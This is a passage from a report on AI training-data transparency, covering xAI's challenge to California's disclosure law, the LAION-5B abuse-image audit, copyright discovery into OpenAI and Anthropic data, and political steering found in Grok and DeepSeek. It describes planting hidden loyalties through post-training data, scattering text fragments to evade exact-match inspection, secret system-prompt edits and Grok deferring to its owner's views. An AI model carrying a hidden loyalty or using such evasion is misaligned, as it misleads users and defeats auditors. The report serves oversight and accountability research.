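xAI filed its complaint against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025, and made three constitutional claims. The First Amendment protects people from having to speak as well as from having to stay silent, and xAI argues that California is forcing it to talk about how it builds its chatbot, Grok. It adds that the state wants to influence what Grok says by putting pressure on the data behind it.

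The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and they lose their value once they are public. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later argued that even a partial list of sources could reveal to rivals which data to collect. Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to obey because it leaves terms such as "dataset" undefined and its list of topics open-ended.

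xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continues. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that it had not.

Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found xAI's description of its own datasets "generalized" and "abstract". The company had not shown how its datasets differ from its competitors' in ways that deserve protection. LawAI, a research institute, illustrates the difficulty by supposing that xAI has invented a better way to filter data. xAI could still disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method.

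xAI has since made its own argument harder. Its European summaries disclose that it trained Grok on scientific texts, legal documents, social media posts and source code, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* adds more than a million hours of video, including videos from X, Musk's social network. Facts like these can hardly be secret in California. The claim is more plausible for older systems, because a company that released a model in 2022 had no warning that it would one day have to describe the data.

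On vagueness, Bernal thought the twelve topics made up for an unclear phrase. He also observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

The free-speech claim troubled Bernal more. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal held that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and the government may regulate commercial speech more freely. Before relying on a model, for example, someone might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as proof that California wanted to change Grok's opinions. Bernal replied that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and that the law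 does not regulate models' output.

He nevertheless wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on this claim. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than is necessary.

xAI appealed later in March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is a natural one about a law whose list of topics is open-ended.

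The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only the refusal to suspend the law, so the constitutional claims could continue after the appeal is decided.

### The test the judges choose

How hard it is to defend a law that compels speech depends on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

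| Test | What the state must show | Position in this case |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict scrutiny** | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Laws rarely survive | xAI wants this test |
| ***Central Hudson*** | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Bernal applied this test |
| ***Zauderer*** | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial interest, and does not burden the speaker unduly. Most laws survive | Supporters of the law want this test |

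The two named tests come from 1980s Supreme Court cases and apply only to commercial speech. Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures California requires as factual and uncontroversial, which would have satisfied *Zauderer*, but he chose the stricter test because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and groups ask the Ninth Circuit to apply the relaxed *Zauderer* test instead. They compare the training-data summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute, which works on free-speech law at Columbia University, also argues for a relaxed test in a separate brief, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

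Earlier rulings offer some support to each side. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about radio-frequency exposure from phones carried in a pocket. In 2024 it applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech, misinformation and other contested subjects. It also blocked a law requiring online businesses to assess the risks their products pose to children, because such reports require a business to express its opinion.

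A list of data sources is more like the phone warning than like those reports. Other AI laws are more vulnerable to this kind of challenge. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and information about their risk assessments, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both involve judgments about danger, which a company could portray as opinions the state is forcing it to express. A broad ruling for xAI could therefore endanger laws that matter more for safety than AB 2013 does. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a spokesperson for one of the groups behind the brief, who puts xAI's chance of winning at "probably pretty low", though that group has an interest in the outcome.

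The companies' vague answers could make the law harder to defend under *Central Hudson*, which requires California to show that the summaries directly help consumers. xAI can argue that no one learned much from what OpenAI and Anthropic posted. The state could require more detail, but then it would have to show that the extra detail was necessary.

### Why such laws may fail even if they survive

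In January 2026, Shen and colleagues compared data transparency laws with the nutrition labels that inspired many of them. They identified what they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what lawmakers want and what they require. A Californian who wants to know whether a model was trained on her personal data will read only that the datasets "may include personal information". To get an answer, she would need to submit a membership query, which no current law lets her do.

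The Labor Federation wanted workers to know about biased data behind the systems that might be used to evaluate them. Checking for that bias requires a large random sample of the data, or all of it. Even then, the developer can give some examples more weight than others during training, and no transparency law covers that choice. Shen and colleagues mention weighting as a way to correct bias, but it can introduce bias just as well. Halden's engineer might have needed only 40 conversations if he could have given each ten times the usual weight.

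Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

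Competitors can go to court themselves, but they may lose. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over claims about the pomegranate juice in one of its drinks. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

Food labels are easier to check than training-data disclosures, because anyone can send a carton of juice to a laboratory without the manufacturer's cooperation. Regulators have no comparable test for how much of a model's training data was synthetic, or whether the developer licensed it. The FDA also employs many scientists, while state governments have few people who understand AI. The comparison suggests that a labeling law without inspectors will produce many wrong labels. It doesn't show that labels always fail, since Shen and colleagues see signs of stricter enforcement in Mexico.

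Disclosing training data honestly can also cost a developer more than withholding the information. A company that names its sources gives copyright owners evidence to use against it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about its training data. At $2,500 per violation, California would have to prove 600,000 violations to match that sum. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally decide not to comply.

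The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing people's behavior. American home buyers may face 50 disclosure forms for a federal loan, but the forms have not stopped predatory lending. Consumers also need alternatives, and they have little choice if every good model was trained on as much of the web as its developer could collect.

Companies can also adapt to a disclosure rule without improving anything. After the United States began requiring labels for sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a manufacturer is less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. Similarly, writing "may include" protects an AI company whatever its datasets contain, but a worried reader can't learn from it what is in them.

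Shen and colleagues checked how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had responded to AB 2013. All three had posted statements, and Anthropic's was the most detailed. None was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to give anyone grounds to demand better practices.

### Repairing the law

Shen and colleagues still support disclosure. They recommend that a law have one clear goal and require the information needed to meet it. One agency should enforce the law, with enough staff and with penalties that match the scale of the violation. Companies should submit their summaries in a common format to a single website. If lawmakers require statements that nobody can currently check, they should also create a way to check them. The researchers also call for work on technical checks, such as marked texts that a data owner puts online to see whether a model has learned them.

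The European Union has already adopted several of these ideas. It has a standard form, an enforcement agency and large fines, but developers still leave out the domain names that the form requires. The standard form makes such omissions easier to spot than they are in California, but someone still has to act on them.

The recommendation that has worked best so far is to write disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. Johnston interpreted Anthropic's statement by comparing it with the system card and the court record. Johnston also suggests that a required statement leaves a paper trail, which could help hold a company accountable for negligent or deceptive practices. This is probably AB 2013's best use against a dishonest developer. A false statement may go unnoticed for years, but if a whistleblower or lawsuit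 later reveals the truth, the company will have lied in public and under a legal duty.

Another California bill would have dealt with part of the specification gap. It would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they train on and answer rights owners' questions about them within 30 days, according to AGORA's *California AB 412* (2025). In December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, as Wu reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). The bill is now defunct. Its requirements might have been easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish a broader summary, because whether a developer trained on a particular book is a question of fact, not opinion.

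## Outsiders who searched the training data itself: LAION-5B and the copyright lawsuits

An author who asks a developer whether it trained on her book still has to trust the answer. A few outsiders have been able to examine training data themselves, either because it was public or because a judge ordered a company to show it to them. They found child abuse images in one widely used dataset, and evidence that an AI company had downloaded millions of pirated books. A public summary of the training data probably wouldn't have revealed either.

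### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion images (Fortune, 2023) for training image generators. Each entry pairs a caption with a link to an image on the web, which users have to download from the original site. Stability AI, which trained its Stable Diffusion generator on LAION-5B, funded the dataset's development, according to 404 Media.

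In 2023, David Thiel searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. He was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Thiel kept pursuing the subject after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had come across a link to such material.

Thiel couldn't download the pictures and look at them, because possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) instead narrowed the search using LAION's published scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He then ran the links through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that turns a picture into a short code called a perceptual hash. The code barely changes if someone resizes or compresses the picture. Child-protection organizations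 keep lists of codes for known abuse images, so a computer can recognize one without anybody viewing it.

To find abuse images that were not on any list, Thiel looked for entries whose images resembled ones already matched. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped check the candidates.

The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside organizations confirmed over 1,000 of them, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023). The true number was probably higher, because many of the links had stopped working. The suspected images made up less than one entry in a million, so a reviewer who drew a million entries at random would more likely than not have seen none of them. Thiel succeeded largely because he had lists to compare against.

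The images' effect on the models is less clear. The Stanford paper, quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse*, cautions that they did not necessarily change a model's output drastically, because a model can combine what it learned about children with what it learned about sex. The paper expresses more concern about repeated copies of the same picture, which can reinforce a model's images of particular victims.

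LAION took the dataset down after the study appeared. It compared its index with lists from child-protection organizations and Stanford, removed 2,236 links, and in August 2024 published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. The cleanup did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on them.

404 Media found messages in LAION's public chat channel showing that its leaders had known such images might be in their datasets. They still published the index, which allowed Thiel to check it. A company that collects pictures from the web and keeps them private may well hold some of the same material, but outsiders can't run Thiel's search on its data. Publishing data therefore exposes a developer to criticism that more secretive competitors avoid.

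### What fully open language models allow

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models along with the weights. The data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a 2025 model, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. About 1.7 million of those documents are post-training data, which is close to the size of the post-training set in the Halden example.

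Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so researchers at Ai2 and several universities built a tool to search them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it traces a model's answer to passages in the training data:

1. Starting from each token in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data. It discards runs that are part of longer ones, and runs that cross the end of a sentence.
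2. It keeps the rarest runs. To estimate how rare a run is, it multiplies together the frequencies of the run's tokens, so long runs with unusual words score best. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. For each remaining run, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it.
4. It merges runs that overlap, then ranks the documents by how closely they match the subject of the conversation.

This takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer. The tool is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the tool can look up a phrase as you would a word in a dictionary, without going through the whole text.

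In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found web pages with the same wording, and the user could judge whether those pages were reliable. In another, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The most relevant document for each answer scored an average of 1.82 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3, so even the best match is often only loosely related to the conversation.

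The tool may also find the fewest matches in the text an auditor most wants to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to study moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Of the text that matched training data, 86 percent was in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent was in the decision itself. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, but the tool would still give an auditor little help in finding where the model learned to decide as it did.

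The tool also fails when wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. Each new name split a match in two, leaving fragments so short that many documents contained them. For longer snippets, the true source no longer ranked first.

If Halden's 400 conversations were in OLMo's data, OLMoTrace would probably miss them whenever the model praised Halden in wording that didn't appear in them. The published data would be more useful than the tool, because anyone could count how often Halden wins a comparison without asking Ai2's permission or telling it what they suspected. They would still have to trust that Ai2 had published all the data it used.

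### Inspecting OpenAI's data under a court's supervision

Most leading developers publish nothing of the kind, but a lawsuit can force them to show their data. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. By February 2024, the *Times* had asked for a list of every item in OpenAI's training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the pre-training data for the models behind ChatGPT.

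The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) gives the publishers' side of what followed. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running.

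In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the *Times* had asked for a change to that machine and had wrongly stored its work on a temporary drive. It says that no data was lost and that the *Times* only had to run the searches again. The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

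Microsoft had also post-trained some of OpenAI's models. In March 2025 Microsoft and the publishers agreed on how to inspect that data, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) made the agreement binding:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| **People** | Lawyers, experts and others cleared to see "attorneys' eyes only" material. They sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the publishers name them to Microsoft five business days ahead |
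| **Place and time** | A secure room that Microsoft chooses, from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, with five days' notice. Long searches may run overnight |
| **Machine** | Microsoft's secured laptop with search tools. The inspectors may ask for other software, which Microsoft must approve |
| **Devices** | No phones, cameras or drives, except to copy notes at the end of the day under supervision |
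| **Notes** | Inspectors may record file names, counts and match scores, but may not copy the data |
| **Printouts** | Limited portions for court papers, on request. If Microsoft objects, the judge decides |
| **Supervision** | Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying |

These rules protect Microsoft's secrets and still let a suspicious expert run their own searches. The main weakness is that Microsoft supplies both the data and the machine, so the inspectors can't tell whether anything is missing.

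The searches did produce evidence. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), the publishers had listed 10.8 million works by September 2026, and their experts contended that 6.3 million of them, about 58 percent, had been used in training. The publishers also say OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use in linguistics and related research.

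Testing the chatbot from outside would have revealed far less. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 in which the model had repeated one of the publishers' articles word for word. Experts for three of the publisher groups used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to recite articles and, by OpenAI's account, recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' works. OpenAI cites these figures as evidence that its models rarely copy, but they also show that very little of a model's training data can be recovered from its answers.

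In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say one of OpenAI's witnesses, questioned for a second time in April, revealed that the company had been able to search its data all along and had already searched it for their articles. They also accuse it of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations that it should have kept. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent millions of dollars on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public documents, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

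In September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. OpenAI relies on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and the US government has backed its argument. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Where Anthropic got its books

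In 2024, writers sued Anthropic over how it had obtained and used their books. Discovery in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought out that history in detail, and the writers learned more from the company's records than from its model. They did not allege that the chatbot Claude had given users copies of their books.

In early 2021 Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books. Later that year he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

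On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He ruled that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use, and the writers could take that claim to trial. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion. The Epoch Times (2025) puts the number of works at around 500,000, or about $3,000 each. The company also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

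A list of works was easier to draw up here than in the newspaper case because the pirate libraries had catalogs. The two sides could match books by title, author and ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition, without comparing the texts. But a catalog of downloaded books shows only that Anthropic had the files, not which of them it used to train a particular model.

This kind of evidence also depends on the company keeping its records. Authors are also suing OpenAI over its alleged use of pirated books, and part of the dispute concerns training datasets that OpenAI deleted. Law360 reports that in November 2025 a judge ordered the company's in-house lawyers to share their messages about the deletion. The messages may reveal why OpenAI deleted the datasets, but they are a poor substitute for the data.

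### What counts as being "in" the data

Searching text is harder than checking a catalog, because someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same. The *Times* and the *Daily News* group asked the judge to rule only on articles that pass two tests, and to leave weaker matches to a jury. At least 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the developer's copy, and the two texts must share an unbroken run of 16 words. The publishers removed quotations before comparing the texts, presumably because many papers print the same quotes.

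These tests are deliberately strict, and even lightly edited text fails them. If someone replaced every fifteenth word of an article, any reader would still recognize it and 80 percent of its three-word sequences would survive, but no unbroken run would be longer than 14 words.

Shen and colleagues call membership in a dataset an inherently fuzzy concept. In their hypothetical example, a court's inspector searches for exact strings, but the owner of the text cares just as much about paraphrases, translations and copies with typos. A looser test would catch more of these, but it would also flag articles by two reporters who described the same event independently.

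Conversely, a model can sometimes recite a passage that an exact search of its training data would not find. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models from scratch. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of passages from its training data and recorded which passages it continued exactly for the next 25 tokens. They then deleted every copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted passages.

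Most of these cases have ordinary explanations. The data still contained near-copies that differed by a few tokens, or shorter pieces of the passage. Some passages were lists or number sequences that a model could continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 percent. The experiment therefore shows that whether a developer has removed a text can depend on the definition of removal, but not that models often reproduce articles they never saw.

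A second experiment matters more if the developer is dishonest. The researchers chose six passages and built training sets that contained no long run of words from them but were designed to teach a model to recite them. One way was to cut a passage into short overlapping pieces and scatter them through the data. Each piece was too short to count as a match, but a model trained on them could reproduce the passage. A developer could do the same with a newspaper article, then truthfully report that inspectors had searched the data for any run of 16 words from it and found none.

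Shorter search strings would catch this trick, but they would also match much unrelated text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that any way of comparing texts can fully solve the problem, because whoever prepares the data can build in knowledge of a passage without including the passage itself. The Phantom Transfer experiment did much the same with a preference.

### Looking for data that shapes a loyalty

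Thiel had lists of known images, the newspapers had their own articles, and the book authors had ISBNs. An auditor looking for a planted loyalty has no such material to match against and has to search for a pattern or a purpose, which neither Thiel nor the lawyers in the copyright cases were trying to do.

The copyright inspectors had access to post-training data in Microsoft's secure room, the kind of data to which Halden's engineer added 400 conversations. An expert searching such data for newspaper articles would pass over advice about transformers, because it matches no article. If the expert did read some of the advice and became suspicious, the confidentiality rules would make it difficult to warn electricity companies or the press.

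Discovery also requires a legal claim. An electricity company that had overpaid for Halden's equipment could sue and demand to see the training data, but only after the harm was done and only if it had some reason to suspect the model. If Judge Stein decides that training on articles is fair use, other publishers will have less reason to sue, and fewer outsiders will see these datasets. Claims about pirated copies could still go ahead, as they did against Anthropic, but lawyers in those cases would examine download records rather than post-training conversations.

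Unlike a volunteer searching public data, a court can question employees under oath, order a company to preserve files and punish it for destroying them. These powers make lying riskier, and an engineer who knew about the 400 conversations might admit it when questioned. But the lawyers would have to ask about them, and if the engineer had acted alone, everyone else at the company could honestly deny that they existed.

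Open data allows a broader search, because outsiders can look for whatever they like and compare results. They could have another model screen the post-training answers for signs of persuasion. Ai2 makes this possible for OLMo by publishing its training data. Hidden loyalties would do the most damage in the most capable and widely used models, whose developers keep their training data private.

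## Grok and DeepSeek: steering found by outsiders in deployed chatbots

Outsiders who can't see a company's training data can still question its chatbot and sometimes download the model's weights. In 2025, users and researchers found political steering this way in xAI's Grok, which is built into X, and in the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outside testing was a good way to check whether the behavior was real. Testers could also largely trace its source in DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public, but they needed xAI's help to trace it in Grok. They could not determine what anyone had intended.

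### Three episodes with Grok

Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that in February 2025, a user asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X and demanded to see its instructions. The reply included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits screenshots of this instruction to an account called Wyatt Walls, and several other users also pointed it out.

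Screenshots like these are weak evidence on their own, because a chatbot can produce a false account of its own instructions. But in this case xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk was not involved.

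xAI also said that it left Grok's system prompt open for users to read. But the prompt itself told Grok never to display it, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. Babuschkin explained this as a precaution against instructions slipping into ordinary answers.

In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. The replies were public, so nobody had to probe for them. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt on X, which had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI also did not release the modified prompt's wording. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but this time xAI did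 not confirm it.

xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. It also added a check to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and promised constant monitoring. Around the same time, Grok questioned how many people had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was responsible.

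The next complaints came in early July. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users linked a rightward shift in Grok's answers to a new line in its prompt, which told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, describes hearing about this, paying $22.50 for a month's subscription and reproducing the behavior on the first attempt. Willison asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Hamas" or "Gaza". The Decoder reported similar searches on abortion and immigration, and noted that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk's views.

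xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison quotes. When someone asks the model what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions. But it knows that xAI made it, so it looks for what xAI or Musk has said and aligns itself with the company. The statement also described a similar fault: asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt to prevent both and posted the changes on GitHub.

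### What outsiders could establish about Grok

The behavior was real in all three episodes. xAI admitted it in February, anyone on X could see it in May, and several people reproduced it in July. But the evidence that the February and May changes were made in the system prompt came mainly from xAI. The instruction about Musk and Trump was deliberate, since somebody had to write it, but outsiders can't tell whether an employee acted alone or on orders, and a company would have reason to blame the employee in either case.

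Grok's July searches for Musk's views are harder to judge. Nobody found an instruction to consult Musk, so the habit probably came from Grok's training combined with its search tool, as xAI says. But a model deliberately trained to defer to its owner might run the same searches, and outsiders could not examine Grok's weights. Still, users could see the searches, which anyone planting a secret loyalty would want to avoid. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also observed in May that Grok had often contradicted Musk on subjects such as immigration and transgender issues.

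These cases don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many similar changes went unnoticed, but researchers can measure one in experiments with test models.

A training-data summary would not have disclosed the February or May change, because a system prompt is not training data. xAI could have filled in every field of the European form accurately while Grok was ignoring its owner's critics. xAI now publishes Grok's system prompts, which addresses this gap, but it does so voluntarily. The company later sued California to avoid describing its training data.

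Publishing a chatbot's prompt helps only if that prompt is the one in use. Users can ask the chatbot to recite its prompt and compare the answer with the published version, though a dishonest developer could train the model to recite the published version. A loyalty trained into the model, like the one to Halden, would not appear in the prompt.

### How the US government tested DeepSeek

Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, outsiders can run its models on their own computers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September, compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation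 used 19 benchmarks, most of which tested ability or security.

CAISI tested for political steering by asking models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI compared the answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. A model's score is the average percentage of those talking points that its answers agree with.

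DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models. V3.1 agreed with 5 percent of these narratives in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI is hardly neutral. President Trump's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing that "American AI dominates". CAISI also chose the questions and decided what counted as a talking point. But anyone can download the same weights and try other questions, and academics who ran their own tests found a similar pattern.

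In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in September, so the scores aren't comparable. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an auditor who tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem.

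CAISI's public evaluations in 2026 do not cover political steering. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, written with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking.

A government can stop its own auditor from publishing for reasons unrelated to the models. In June Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports, although its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would continue testing for them (Khanna, 2026).

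Other groups have since run similar tests. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, found that DeepSeek switched to CCP messaging in about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics, including some about other countries' politics.

### Where DeepSeek's censorship sits

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters on DeepSeek's servers monitor conversations in the company's own app and interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of R1 through the API, the separate interface that businesses use to connect their software to DeepSeek's servers. The test used 646 sensitive prompts, nearly all in Chinese, and in some cases the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

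Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that a downloaded copy of the model also censors its answers, so those filters are not the only cause. They first had to separate political censorship from the safety refusals that most developers build in. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the CCP was little use for this, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of the prompts, many of which asked for something harmful.

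Naseh and colleagues therefore built their own collection of questions. They drew topics from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept the approximately 10,030 that R1 censored. Because they selected for censorship, the total indicates the range of questions affected, but not how often a typical user would encounter censorship.

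R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these prompts it skipped the reasoning, giving a stock statement favorable to China in 97 percent of cases and refusing in the rest. DeepSeek's V3, which shares R1's pre-trained base, censored much less, so most of the difference probably arose in post-training. Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison for a closed model such as Grok 4, because they can't test the weights separately from the company's filters.

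Other developers can partly undo the censorship. Some have edited R1's weights so that it answers sensitive questions while keeping most of its ability. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A second model, trained on the first one's output, said evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Unlike this censorship, the bias in the Phantom Transfer experiment did carry over, so a company that buys a model derived from DeepSeek's has to test that particular model.

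### Innocent explanations

A model trained on Chinese text could pick up the government's positions without anyone at the company intending it, because censors have shaped that text. American models show some of this effect. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, in researchers' tests, GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further toward Beijing's positions when they answered in Chinese instead of English.

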